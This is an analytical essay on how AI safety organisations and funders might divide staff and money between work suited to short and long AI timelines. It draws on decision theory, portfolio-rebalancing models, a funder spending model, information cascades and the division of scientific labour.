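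In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord wants the safety community as a whole to cover every plausible period, with individuals specialising in the work they are best placed to do instead of each dividing their time. One of his examples is a European AI project, which would be pointless to start if transformative AI is two years away but could be the most important thing to work on if it is ten years away. It makes sense for a few people to work on it full time, rather than for everyone in AI safety to give it a tenth of their week.

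Ord suspects the community already leans heavily towards short timelines, though he admits it is hard to know what everyone is working on. One reader of the Forethought essay disagreed. Outside alignment (making AI pursue the goals its makers intend), this reader had seen almost no research on how to solve problems if timelines were short. Both could be right if alignment researchers are planning for short timelines and most other researchers are not.

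Simeon Campos, who works on AI governance, took a similar view of the community in an online discussion soon after ChatGPT came out. He had fairly short timelines but wanted funders to hedge for long ones too, for instance by supporting AI safety work in China. He thought optimising over a whole distribution of timelines was too demanding for individuals, and even for organisations, and that they should instead aim to solve their part of the problem by a particular year.

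Ord and Campos agree that large funders should spread their effort and that individuals can specialise. Returns to scale help explain why, since a large funder is the most likely to meet diminishing returns and the least likely to end up with teams that are too small. Ord and Campos differ more on how someone should choose a speciality. Ord would compare projects across the whole distribution of timelines, while Campos would start from a date.

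The training organisation can probably use both methods in turn. Choosing a strategy takes only a few estimates and one probability, so ignoring the distribution at that stage saves very little effort. Once the staff have chosen a strategy, a target year makes it much easier to decide whom to hire and what to finish first. But if every organisation chose the same year, the community would lose the spread that both men want.

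### Diversifying and hedging

An organisation that divides its effort because returns diminish is *diversifying*, and it expects to do more good as a result. Dividing effort to make results less uncertain, even if the organisation expects to do no more good or somewhat less, is *hedging* out of risk aversion. Ord uses "hedging" more loosely, to mean giving extra weight to the possibility of AI arriving early because the world is least prepared for it.

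The two motives can lead to different divisions. With constant returns and a probability of 0.40, the organisation's options look like this:

| People on short-horizon work | Points if timelines are short | Points if timelines are long | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 | 68 |
| 10 | 50 | 80 | 68 |
| 16 | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| 20 | 80 | 60 | 68 |

Moving 16 people removes all the risk. This perfect hedge is the same at any probability because it depends only on the payoffs. The logarithmic formula gives 10 people at this probability, and its answer changes with the probability. If the probability fell to 0.20, teaching would be worth 84 points and the hedge still only 68, so the organisation would give up 16 points for certainty.

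Buchak (2023) argues in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* that accepting such a loss can be rational. In her theory, a cautious person may give the chance of a better result less weight than its probability. Suppose the staff use the square of the probability as the weight. Teaching guarantees 20 points and has a 60% chance of 80 more, so they would value it at 20 + 0.36 × 80, or about 49 points. They would still value the hedge at 68.

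Not knowing the probability can be another reason to hedge. If the staff know only that the probability is between 0.2 and 0.6, teaching has an expected value between 52 and 84 points, while the 16-person hedge is worth 68 points at any probability in that range. Buchak shows that people who dislike this kind of ambiguity can have reason to divide their giving when one option does well in exactly the cases where the other does badly.

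Others reject risk aversion in altruistic choices. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, argues that people may be cautious when choosing for themselves but should maximise expected welfare when choosing for others. Tomasik likewise advises altruists to support the single charity with the highest expected value.

The most useful objection for an organisation comes from *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022). The paper distinguishes aversion to risk in how well the world goes from aversion to risk in one's own contribution, and shows that the second can make everyone's efforts achieve less. In one example, two people each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives but does a little harm, and a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. Exactly one of the two risky projects will succeed. If both people want to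 be sure of making a difference, they will both choose the safe project. Together they will save four lives and do some harm, although the two risky projects would have saved as many lives without the harm.

A school and a safety team hedge each other, because each does best on the timeline where the other does worst. If they are separate organisations, each faces a lot of risk, but the world faces much less. Having each organisation do both jobs would protect each one's track record but add overhead.

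Risk aversion about how well the world goes is easier to defend, but it doesn't necessarily favour a portfolio. Buchak notes that a cautious donor may do best to give everything to a charity that protects against an existing danger. If the world is in most danger on short timelines, this risk aversion could favour moving all 20 people to short-horizon work.

An altruistic organisation therefore has little reason to hedge just to be sure that its own work mattered. Ord points out that people imagine feeling like a "chump" if AI makes years of their work obsolete, but that this feeling doesn't show that they chose badly. Staff who wanted to minimise their largest possible regret would move 12 people and fall 24 points short of the best result on either timeline, even if they thought short timelines had only a 5% chance.

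The organisation might still have a practical reason for caution. If one bad result would make its funders leave, it would lose the good it could have done later. The staff can count that loss in the expected value, as they counted grants in the switching cost, without being risk-averse.

### Work that is useful on both timelines

The staff may be able to avoid much of this choice by finding work that is useful on either timeline. In a reply to the Forethought essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that work aimed at short timelines usually transfers fairly well to long ones, but that work aimed at long timelines transfers less well to short ones in practice. This was one of his reasons for saying that most people should focus on short timelines. Another was his 50% probability that AI research and development would be fully automated within five years.

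The payoff table includes some transfer, since short-horizon work is worth 60 points if timelines are long. If the safety measures stayed useful for longer and that figure rose to 80, the loss from switching early would fall from 40 points to 20, and the threshold would fall from 0.40 to 0.25. At 100, short-horizon work would be at least as good as teaching on every timeline, so the probability of short timelines would no longer affect the choice.

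The short courses for experienced engineers also work for both timelines. They were worth 60 points if timelines are short and 85 if they are long, because engineers can use what they learn immediately and still have long careers ahead. The courses need only one team and do better in both cases than dividing the staff equally between teaching and short-horizon work, which gives 50 and 80.

Running the short courses also makes mistakes less serious. The courses would fall 20 points short of the best strategy if timelines are short and 15 if timelines are long, whereas teaching could fall short by 60 and short-horizon work by 40. If the probability of short timelines is 0.40, the courses are worth 75 points and perfect information would raise that to 92. The value of perfect information therefore falls from 24 points to 17, so the staff have less to gain from studying forecasts.

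The staff need a way to check claims that a project suits every timeline, because such claims are easy to make. With constant returns, every division between teaching and short-horizon work is worth 68 points when the probability of short timelines is 0.40. A project that serves both timelines improves on those divisions only if it is worth more than 68 points at that probability. The short courses are worth well over 68, but a project worth 50 points if timelines are short and 70 if they are long would be worth only 62. The staff could do better on both timelines than with this project by dividing their time between the two strategies they already have.

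## Moving a portfolio gradually as the evidence changes

Suppose the training organisation has 10 people teaching and 10 on short-horizon work, which is the best division under logarithmic returns when the probability of short timelines is 0.40. If new evidence raises the probability to 0.50, the best number on short-horizon work rises to 12. Whether two teachers should move, and how quickly, depends on what kind of loss the move would cause.

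### How costs shape the moves

Some reorganisations take the same amount of planning however many people move. If that planning uses up 2 points, the staff should leave the teams alone when 10 people are on short-horizon work, because having 12 would be worth only 1.0 point more. If only 9 people were on short-horizon work, increasing the number to 12 would gain 2.3 points, so the staff should move all three people at once. Moving fewer would take just as much planning and gain less.

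If there is no planning cost but each person who moves costs 0.4 points, they should do something different. Going from 10 people to 11 gains 0.75 points, and going from 11 to 12 gains only 0.25. One person should therefore move and the other should stay. The table assumes that the target then stays at 12:

| Cost of moving | Leave the teams alone if short-horizon work has | Otherwise move to |
|---|---|---|
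| 2 points per reorganisation | 10–14 people | 12 |
| 0.4 points per person | 11–13 people | 11 or 13, whichever is nearer |
| Both | 9–15 people | 11 or 13, whichever is nearer |

Alcala and Fahim (2018), in *Balancing small fixed and proportional transaction cost in trading strategies*, study an investor who pays both fixed and proportional costs. They call the outer range the *hold region* and the inner one the *destination region*. Applied to shares of effort, the hold region is an inaction band. Managers at the training organisation leave staffing alone while it is within the hold region of 9–15, and when they do reorganise, they stop within the destination region of 11–13.

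An investor's portfolio keeps drifting away from its target as prices change, so the investor also has to decide how often to trade. A random drift takes about four times as long to go twice as far, so doubling the width of the hold region cuts the number of trades to a quarter. It also quadruples the average loss from being off target, because that loss grows with the square of the distance. If the only trading cost is a fixed fee, the best width is proportional to the fourth root of the fee, so the fee has to be 16 times as large to double the width.

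*Asymptotics for Fixed Transaction Costs* (Altarovici, Muhle-Karbe and Soner, 2018) gives figures for an investor who wants 52% of their money in a risky asset and pays $1 per trade. With $5,000, the investor should wait until the share falls to 45% or rises to 59%, then return to 52% in one trade. With $100,000, the limits narrow to 49% and 55%. Likewise, an organisation of 200 people should adjust its shares more readily than the training organisation if its planning costs no more.

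Other costs, such as hiring costs, rise with the speed of the change. If they grow with the square of the speed, very small changes are almost free and large sudden ones are very expensive, so it is best to keep moving a little at a time. In *Rebalancing with Linear and Quadratic Costs*, Liu, Muhle-Karbe and Weber (2017) add a proportional cost to this quadratic one, and there is again a range in which the investor doesn't trade. The range is slightly narrower than with the proportional cost alone, because an investor who can only return slowly has to start sooner.

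### Aiming ahead and moving part of the way

Gârleanu and Heje Pedersen (2013), in *Dynamic Trading with Predictable Returns and Transaction Costs*, solve the problem of an investor whose target portfolio keeps moving and whose costs grow with the square of each trade's size. The investor should aim ahead of the target and move only part of the way towards that aim.

New position = old position + rate × (aim − old position)

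The rate is the same however far away the aim is. If the investor doesn't discount the future, their formula for the rate simplifies to:

(1 − rate) / rate² = cost of moving one unit in one period / loss from being one unit off target for one period

The rate should be a quarter if the ratio on the right is 12. If moving were easier and the ratio were 2, the rate should be a half.

The training organisation loses about 0.26 points over four years, or 0.016 points every three months, if it is one person away from the target. Closing a quarter of the gap every three months is therefore about right if moving one person in that time loses 0.2 points and moving two loses 0.8. This assumes that both teams already exist and that people can move between them without a new round of planning.

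If the target stays at 12, the number of people on short-horizon work changes as follows:

- after one quarter, 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 10.5
- after two quarters, 10.5 + 0.25 × 1.5 = 10.9
- after three quarters, 10.9 + 0.25 × 1.1 = 11.2

Half a person means someone who splits the week between the two teams. After one year the organisation has closed about two-thirds of the gap, and after two years 90% of it. It loses about 0.2 points in total, half from moving people and half from being off target in the meantime. Moving two people at once would lose 0.8 points, and never moving them would lose 1.0.

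So far the organisation has aimed for the present target. If the staff expect the target to change, it should aim for a weighted average of the present target and the targets they expect later. At this rate, the present quarter gets a quarter of the weight, and each later quarter gets three-quarters as much weight as the one before. Suppose an AI company will start accepting outside help in six months, which will raise the target from 12 to 16. The aim is then 14.25, and the organisation should have 11.1 people on short-horizon work after the first quarter instead of 10.5. The extra people will have started learning the work before the company needs them.

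### Why lasting signals deserve more weight

An investor who moves slowly into a position will also leave it slowly. Gârleanu and Heje Pedersen therefore give less weight to a signal that fades quickly, even if it is just as strong today. With the costs above, the weight is:

Weight = 1 / (1 + 3 × fraction of the signal that fades each quarter)

A signal that never fades gets full weight, one that loses a tenth of its strength each quarter gets 77% of full weight, and one that loses half each quarter gets 40%.

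They tested the method on 15 commodity futures, including copper and crude oil, using prices from 1996 to 2009. Their three signals were based on price changes over the past five days, one year and five years, and took about 2.4, 206 and 700 days to lose half their strength. After trading costs, their strategy earned about 20% more return per unit of risk than the best rule that only moved part of the way towards the current target. A simpler rule could trade more slowly, but it would treat the five-day signal the same as the longer-lasting ones. They used the same data to estimate the signals and judge the strategies, so both strategies would probably have earned less in practice.

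The training staff can't apply this directly to their probability of short timelines. If they are calibrated and expect part of a rise to fade, they should already have left that part out of their estimate. But the need for particular work can fade predictably. Suppose the target rises from 10 to 12 only because an AI company wants help with a safety review, and this need halves every quarter. The aim is then 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 10.8, so the staff should move only a fifth of one person's time in the first quarter.

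### If the target falls back, or a deadline is close

Suppose the evidence turns out to be weaker than it looked, and the target returns to 10 after three quarters. The number of people on short-horizon work then falls from 11.2 to 10.9, 10.7 and 10.5 over the next three quarters. The organisation loses about 0.13 points in total from the moves in both directions. It would have lost 1.6 points if it had moved two people in one step and then moved them back in one step.

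A penalty proportional to the number of people moved would produce hysteresis instead. At 0.4 points per person, one teacher would have moved to short-horizon work and stayed there when the target fell back to 10, because returning would gain only 0.24 points.

Closing 25% of the gap each quarter is too slow if most of the benefit depends on a deadline. Suppose a strong signal raises the probability from 0.40 to 0.73 and the target from 10 people to 16. An AI company will choose its safety measures in 12 months, and each person needs six months to learn the work. Only people who move in the first two quarters will be ready in time, and at this rate only 2.6 of the 6 additional people needed will have moved by then.

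Gârleanu and Heje Pedersen's rule of moving at a fixed rate is for an investor with no deadline, so it is the wrong rule here. The staff should work backwards from the deadline and move three people in each of the first two quarters. Moving them loses 3.6 points, and the new division is worth about 10.5 points more than the old one if all six are ready in time.

Gradual movement also works badly for starting a new team. If all 20 people were teaching and the target for short-horizon work were 12, the new team would have 3 people after one quarter, 5.3 after two and 6.9 after three. If the team needed 8 people to keep running, it would achieve nothing for most of a year while the school kept losing teachers. The organisation should start by moving at least enough people to make the team useful, then adjust gradually.

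### Reweighting compared with a full switch

The training organisation loses 10 points by switching fully and another 10 by switching back. Small adjustments between established teams can lose only a fraction of a point, although this advantage disappears if each one needs its own plan. Reweighting also limits the harm from a wrong guess. With constant returns, equal teams score 30 points below the best strategy if timelines are short and 20 below if they are long. Committing everyone to the wrong strategy doubles those losses to 60 and 40.

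A growing organisation can change the balance of its work through hiring, without moving existing staff. If the training organisation hired five people for short-horizon work, that work's share would rise from 50% to 60% and all ten teachers could stay in their roles. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has done something similar. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it set up a team in 2025 to plan for transformative AI within a few years. It kept its other AI teams, which hedge across timelines. Its commitments to AI safety rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expects them to exceed $1 billion in 2026.

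A full switch is easier to explain than a gradual one, because staff and funders can see what the organisation has decided and when. After a series of small changes, it can be hard to tell whether managers are following the evidence or avoiding an argument. Publishing the target portfolio and the planned rate of change would help, since anyone could then check whether the organisation had moved as far as it said it would. But if the staff agree that timelines are probably short and a deadline is near, a gradual plan may be a way to put off a switch they ought to make.

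### How fast should a funder spend?

Funders face a similar problem with money. They can spend it now, or save it and spend more later. Cook and Corlouer's 2022 model treats all the money for AI safety as belonging to one funder, who buys two things. *Research* includes technical knowledge and skilled researchers, and *influence* is control over how companies develop AGI. For money and research, the model's yearly changes are roughly:

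Change in money = investment returns − spending

Change in research = (spending on research)^0.3 − 3% of existing research

New research scales with spending raised to the power of 0.3, so doubling the spending produces only 23% more of it. Influence has even lower returns to spending, and half of it disappears in about 2.8 years. It also becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it.

In the model, research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, and the chance that AGI goes well is an S-shaped function of preparedness. The model multiplies each year's chance by the probability that AGI arrives that year and adds up the results, giving later years slightly less weight. It looks for the best spending plan using *optimal control*, a method for choosing a whole path of actions when each one affects what is possible later. The search is numerical and may miss the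 best plan.

The results below are average yearly spending between 2022 and 2030, as a share of the funder's capital. The difficulty levels correspond to 25%, 10% and 4% chances of success if AGI had arrived in 2022.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

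In the hard case, moving the median timeline from 2040 to 2030 raises the best annual spending rate from 8% to 35%. If investments return 20% a year, a funder who spends 8% ends the year with more money than they started with, while one who spends 35% ends with about a fifth less.

A harder problem favors faster spending if timelines are short and slower spending if they are long. Hard problems start on the flat lower part of the S-curve, where a little extra preparation achieves almost nothing. A funder with decades available can save until there is enough money to reach the steep part, but a funder who expects AGI by 2030 has to start spending immediately.

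In the hard case, the best plan improves on spending a steady 4% a year by only about 12% with a 2030 median and 6% with a 2040 median. A funder who is unsure of the right rate can therefore move towards it gradually without losing much, at least if the median is many years away.

### Keeping a reserve for the final period

Cook and Corlouer also consider a *fire alarm*, a signal shortly before AGI arrives from which the funder learns exactly when it will arrive. A plan's utility is the discounted chance that AGI goes well. This utility is 36% higher than with no alarm if the funder can then spend 10% of the remaining money over six months, and 56% higher if the funder can spend 20% over a year.

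The alarm also raises the best rate of spending before it sounds, even though it might seem like a reason to save. This is probably because the model makes last-minute work more productive when the funder already has more research and influence to build on.

The result supports a large reserve less strongly than it first appears to. The model assumes that the rate of new research after the alarm is proportional to spending raised to the power of 0.05, so a reserve one-tenth as large would produce new research 89% as fast. Most of the benefit comes from having a warning and a plan for using it, which is close to Cook and Corlouer's conclusion. The model also leaves out false alarms. There may be no alarm at all if Toby Ord is right that uncertainty about timelines will last until transformative AI is almost here.

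As a reserve, the training organisation could have a few teachers spend part of each month learning the short-horizon work. They could then change teams within days of a convincing signal instead of six months.

### What has changed since 2022

Several of the model's inputs are now badly out of date. Cook used Metaculus's median of 2040 as a guide to timelines. A median of 2030 was eight years away when he wrote, and is four years away now. He estimated that at least $4 billion was available for AI safety, based on total wealth in the effective altruism community of about $32 billion. Of that, $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the following month. He also estimated that the community spent at most 3% of its capital a year.

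Coefficient Giving's expected commitments for 2026 alone equal a quarter of that $4 billion. The model also assumes that money grows smoothly in proportion to what funders already have, but much of the new money depends on a few companies. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Not all of that money will go to AI safety.

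The largest omission may be that the main model keeps AI capabilities separate from safety research, so AI never makes the research cheaper. Cook and Corlouer thought this would have little effect on the results, but that is hard to accept now that AI does a growing share of research.

Even in 2022, the recommended rates depended heavily on the assumptions. When Cook replaced most of the fixed inputs with ranges a month later, the best constant rate was only 4–6% a year. With separate rates before and after 2030, the best were about 8% and 6%. In the earlier, simpler model from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the recommended rate never exceeded 5% a year, even for aggressive timelines. So the 35% rate applies to one demanding scenario and shouldn't be used as a general rule.

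Nobody seems to have published a full successor to Cook and Corlouer's model, but people have debated the same question in 2026 using rougher estimates. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue for spending most philanthropic money during the intelligence explosion. They think investments could plausibly grow 10- to 100-fold by then, and that AI workers would remove the need to recruit people. In the terms used above, the cost of moving fast would almost disappear, so there would be little reason to start early.

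In its August 2026 reply, *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, the charitable funding platform Manifund reports that a draft by MacAskill suggested large donors might give 5% of their present budget before the end of 2029. Manifund recommends 30–50%. Spread evenly from August 2026, 5% is about 1.5% of the budget a year, and 30–50% is about 9–15% a year. Manifund argues that new organisations need time to decide what to do and earn trust, and that donors need practice at giving away large sums.

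Coefficient Giving's experience supports Manifund's view of the drawbacks of moving quickly, at least for now. It says staff time is the main limit on its impact, even after shortening its investigations so much that it approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. According to *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. AI could remove some of these limits, but MacAskill himself worries that good philanthropy may depend on learning from real projects one after another, which more AI labour could not speed up. Both sides also see value in spending now on projects that will let donors give more effectively later.

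Manifund also argues that waiting to give could shrink a donor's share of total funding, because other future donors hold AI shares too. Suppose a donor could supply half of all philanthropic funding by giving $1 billion this year. If they wait until the money has grown tenfold, their $10 billion might be only 1% of a trillion dollars a year.

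## Allowing for other organisations making the same choice

Suppose ten organisations train AI safety researchers, each with 20 staff and the same payoffs as the training organisation. They read the same forecasts and, if we ignore switching costs, all switch to short-horizon work when the probability of short timelines is above 0.40. If the probability rises from 0.39 to 0.41, all 200 people switch and nobody is left to train researchers.

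An all-or-nothing rule is reasonable for one organisation, because 20 people may barely reduce the valuable work left to do, but that is much less likely to be true of 200. If returns across the whole field are logarithmic, the best short-horizon share is again 60p / (60p + 40(1 − p)), which rises only from 49% to 51%, so about four of the 200 people should move to short-horizon work. If returns diminish more slowly, following a square root, an evenly divided field at p = 0.40 achieves 41% more than one with everybody on the same side.

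In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) describes the same problem in science. He imagines a morning in 1787 when the evidence gives the old phlogiston theory of burning a probability of 0.51 and Lavoisier's new chemistry 0.49. At noon an experiment reverses the probabilities, and every rational chemist changes sides. Anyone in charge of chemistry would have wanted some chemists working on each theory while the evidence was so close.

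Switching costs delay the jump but don't make it smaller. If all ten organisations switch at 0.50, they are all still teaching at 0.49, even though 59% of the field should be doing short-horizon work by then.

### Shared evidence

Ten organisations may agree only because they rely on the same evidence. If METR overestimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, all ten would overestimate the probability of short timelines, even if each reasoned carefully.

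Suppose n estimates are equally accurate, and r is the correlation between the errors of any two. The variance of their average is then (1 + (n − 1)r) / n times the variance of a single estimate. Independent estimates would reach the same accuracy with a smaller number:

Effective number of independent judgements = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation between organisations' errors is 0.8, ten organisations amount to about 1.2 independent judgements, compared with about 3.6 if it is 0.2. If each organisation's probability is typically wrong by 15 percentage points, averaging all ten reduces the error to about 14 points in the first case and 8 in the second. Adding more organisations helps little, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation, so at 0.8 even a thousand organisations would count as about 1.25.

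Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for AI safety organisations. The organisations could estimate it from forecasts that resolve sooner, such as predictions of benchmark scores at the end of each year. Until someone does, staff who hear that nine other organisations share their view should treat the agreement as weak confirmation.

### Copying

Organisations can also agree because they watch each other. An *information cascade* begins when people's best choice is to copy those who chose earlier, whatever their own evidence suggests.

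*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of 100 people choosing between two restaurants. Everyone knows that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. 99 tips favour B and one favours A, but the person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes there. The second person's tip cancels out the first person's, so they fall back on the 51% and choose A too. The third person learns nothing from the second's choice, because the second would have chosen A with either tip. The third is therefore in the same position as the second and also chooses A. All 100 people end up at A, although their tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

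The ten organisations could copy one another in the same way. Suppose they start at 0.40 and each has its own 80/20 signal, perhaps from private conversations with people at AI companies. They decide in turn and see only what the earlier ones did. The first organisation sees the signal and switches. If the second doesn't see it, the two pieces of evidence cancel out, so its probability is back at 0.40 and it tosses a coin. Once both have switched, the third organisation's probability is 0.80 before it considers its own evidence. If it doesn't see the signal, its probability falls to 0.50, which is still above 0.40, so it switches. Since it would switch either way, the others learn nothing from its decision, or from any later one. The tenth organisation sees that nine others have switched, but before it considers its own signal, its probability should still be 0.80, the same as if it had seen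 only the first two switch.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) derives a formula for how often cascades lead to the wrong choice. When each signal is right 80% of the time, the formula gives about 14%. An organisation that relied only on its own signal would be wrong 20% of the time. Ten that pooled their signals and followed the majority would be wrong about 2% of the time, so copying wastes most of what the ten organisations know.

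A switching cost makes it easier for a cascade to keep every organisation on its current strategy. Suppose the threshold is 0.50 and the first organisation keeps teaching. The others infer that it didn't see the signal, which lowers their probability to 0.14. An organisation that did see the signal can only raise its probability to 0.40, so it keeps teaching too, and the first decision to stay can hold back all ten. The effect is probably weaker in practice, because people are much less likely to notice a decision to carry on than a school closing.

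Cascades seem to happen even when the stakes are high. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of 30 years of research, cites evidence that patients waiting for a transplant refuse good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue refused them. AI safety organisations, unlike these patients, can discuss their reasons. The review explains that people's beliefs become more and more accurate if they see the evidence behind earlier decisions as well as the decisions themselves. An organisation that closes its courses could therefore help the others by publishing the evidence behind its decision.

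A cascade depends on the evidence of only a few early movers, so a little public news can end it. If a public 80/20 signal failed to appear, the tenth organisation's probability would fall from 0.80 to 0.50, and its own evidence could again change its decision. But the nine organisations that had already switched would not reopen their courses, because 0.50 is inside their inaction band.

Other organisations can learn more from a reweighting than from a full switch. If an organisation moves 12 of its 20 people and others know that it uses the logarithmic formula, they can work out that its probability is about 0.50. A full switch shows only that the probability is above some threshold. Banerjee makes a similar point about investors who can vary how much they invest. Some economists concluded that herds would disappear if decisions were a matter of degree, but Chari and Kehoe (2002) argue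 in *On the Robustness of Herds* that herds can survive if investors can choose when to act.

### Shared funders

Organisations that disagree about timelines may still switch together if they share a funder. Of the 10 points that the training organisation would lose by closing its courses, 2 are for grants it might lose. If its main funder decides to support short-horizon work instead, closing would lose it only 8 points. Suppose continuing to teach would now lose it 8 points of grants. The losses from closing and continuing are then equal, and the threshold for switching falls from 0.50 to 0.40. Staff who put the probability of short timelines at 0.45 should now switch, even though they have no new evidence about timelines.

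Every other organisation with that funder faces the same change at the same time. An outsider who sees seven schools close might conclude that seven groups of experts expect transformative AI soon, even though only the funder has changed its mind.

### Correcting for crowding

An organisation should also consider how many others already do the work it would move to. Let x be the share of the field doing short-horizon work. If returns are logarithmic, the marginal value of effort is 60p / x for short-horizon work and 40(1 − p) / (1 − x) for long-horizon work.

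At a probability of 0.5 with 80% of the field already on short-horizon work, these rates are:

Short-horizon: 30 / 0.8 = 37.5

Long-horizon: 20 / 0.2 = 100

An extra 1% of the field's effort adds about 0.4 points in short-horizon work and 1 point in long-horizon work. The next organisation should therefore keep teaching, although at this probability it would have been right to switch if the field were evenly divided. Setting the two rates equal gives a threshold that depends on what everyone else is doing:

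Threshold = 40x / (40x + 60(1 − x))

| Share of the field on short-horizon work | Threshold, logarithmic returns | Threshold, square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| 20% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| 90% | 0.86 | 0.67 |

These figures leave out switching costs, which would raise them for an organisation that is still teaching. The original threshold of 0.40 is correct only when the field is evenly divided.

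Nobody seems to have published a count of how the field's people or money are divided between short and long timelines. Coefficient Giving's totals for AI safety cover both. A count could show whether the community leans towards short timelines, as Toby Ord suspects. If the true share is between 50% and 80%, the threshold is between 0.40 and 0.73, and staff whose estimate is 0.55 can't tell whether to switch. A survey of what organisations are working on might help them more than another forecast.

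### Does a divided field learn more?

Kitcher also shows how much a community can lose by agreeing on the best method. He imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray images, which everyone agrees is the better method, or build models by guesswork. In one version, the chance that a method succeeds with n people working on it is:

Chance of success = ceiling × (1 − e^(−kn))

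The ceiling is a method's chance of success with unlimited workers, and k sets how quickly the chance approaches that ceiling as workers are added. Suppose ten chemists can choose between two methods with ceilings of 50% and 40%, k is 0.5, and at most one of the methods can work. If all ten use the better method, their chance of success is about 50%. If five use each, it is about 83%, because the last five people on the better method would have added very little there.

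Kitcher then supposes that the chemists only want a prize, which each person using the successful method has an equal chance of winning. They divide roughly in proportion to the ceilings, which here puts 5.6 people on the better method, close to the ideal of 5.2. Chemists who want the prize therefore do better as a group than chemists who each choose the most promising method. Wanting to stand out could help AI safety in the same way, even though wanting to be sure of making a difference can make a group's choices worse.

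A divided field may also be less likely to settle on a false belief. Zollman (2007) simulated scientists who learn from their own results and from those of the colleagues they communicate with, as doctors might when comparing a familiar drug with a new one. If the new drug is better but does badly at first by chance, doctors in a well-connected group can all see the poor results, abandon the drug and never collect the evidence that would correct the mistake. Groups with fewer connections reached the right answer more often, but took longer.

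Research on stomach ulcers is the usual historical example. In 1954 a large study by the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer found no bacteria living in the human stomach. On the standard account, this led most researchers to give up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, even though the idea later turned out to be correct. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021) uses computer analysis of texts to re-examine whether Palmer's study was the main reason they gave it up, so the case illustrates the problem but is weaker as proof of it.

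Rosenstock, Bruner and O’Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran Zollman's simulations with a wider range of inputs. Communicating less helped only when the problem was very hard, with few researchers, little data in each round and a tiny difference between the options, such as Zollman's success rates of 0.5 and 0.501. On easier problems, it slowed the group down and brought no particular benefit. It is also strange to give up speed on a problem like Zollman's, where a doctor who chooses the worse drug loses only one success in a thousand patients.

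A more basic difference is that these doctors learn about a drug only if someone prescribes it, whereas AI safety organisations get evidence about timelines whichever kind of work they do. A divided field would learn more about how well each kind of work succeeds, but not about when transformative AI will arrive. Learning more about the work is a good reason to keep both kinds going, but it does little to justify organisations hiding evidence from each other when they may have only four years.

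Some diversity in strategy may arise without any plan. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many things that improve a group's solutions, including people's reluctance to change, work by keeping different solutions in use for longer. The same could happen in AI safety if some organisations would lose more than others by switching. If three organisations would lose 5, 10 and 20 points, their thresholds are 0.45, 0.50 and 0.60, so they would switch one at a time as the probability gradually rises.

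### A public call to reconsider

On 28 January 2025, *The Game Board has been Flipped*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, urged people in AI safety to rethink what they were doing. It listed seven recent developments, including forecasts of earlier AGI, Donald Trump's return to the presidency and the release of a cheap but powerful model by the Chinese company DeepSeek. It argued that together these made many AI governance strategies obsolete. It suggested that more people work on public communication, take jobs at leading AI companies and build contacts in the new administration.

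Part of the post's case for short timelines was that nearly everyone the author knew of who had expected longer timelines had moved to under five years. If those people were all reacting to the same few results, their agreement added little evidence beyond those results. The post acknowledged the potential for groupthink, and one commenter on LessWrong read some of the same news as a reason to expect AGI later.

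The post also argued that even a 30% chance of AGI in under four years could make short timelines a top priority, because preparing for them often takes little away from preparing for longer ones. For the training organisation, preparing for short timelines takes a lot away, and a 30% chance is not enough to justify switching. Even if every reader agreed on 30%, the logarithmic formula would put only 39% of the field on short-horizon work.

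So the advice could be right for many readers but not all. The post allowed for this in its discussion of politics, where it said that some people could pursue long-term plans while others worked on near-term change. Its score of 399 points on the Effective Altruism Forum suggests that it was influential, but there seems to be no record of how many readers changed their plans or in which direction.

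### When organisations should move together

Some work succeeds only if many organisations take part. If legislators would ignore a campaign by five AI safety groups but listen to one by eight, the first five gain nothing unless three more join. Kitcher found the same problem with scientific methods that need a critical mass of users. One chemist who changes method achieves nothing, so several have to "jump ship together", as they can when the head of a laboratory moves the whole staff to the new method.

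Joint work of this kind rarely requires everyone to switch. If each of the ten organisations lent two people to a campaign, the campaign would have 20 staff and all the schools could stay open.

In a true emergency, though, keeping one organisation on long-horizon work just to preserve diversity would be a mistake. At a 0.95 probability of short timelines, the logarithmic formula puts 97% of the field on short-horizon work, which for ten organisations rounds to all of them. It would also be a mistake if one event, such as a vote on AI regulation, will decide most of what short-horizon work can achieve and everyone who can help is needed.

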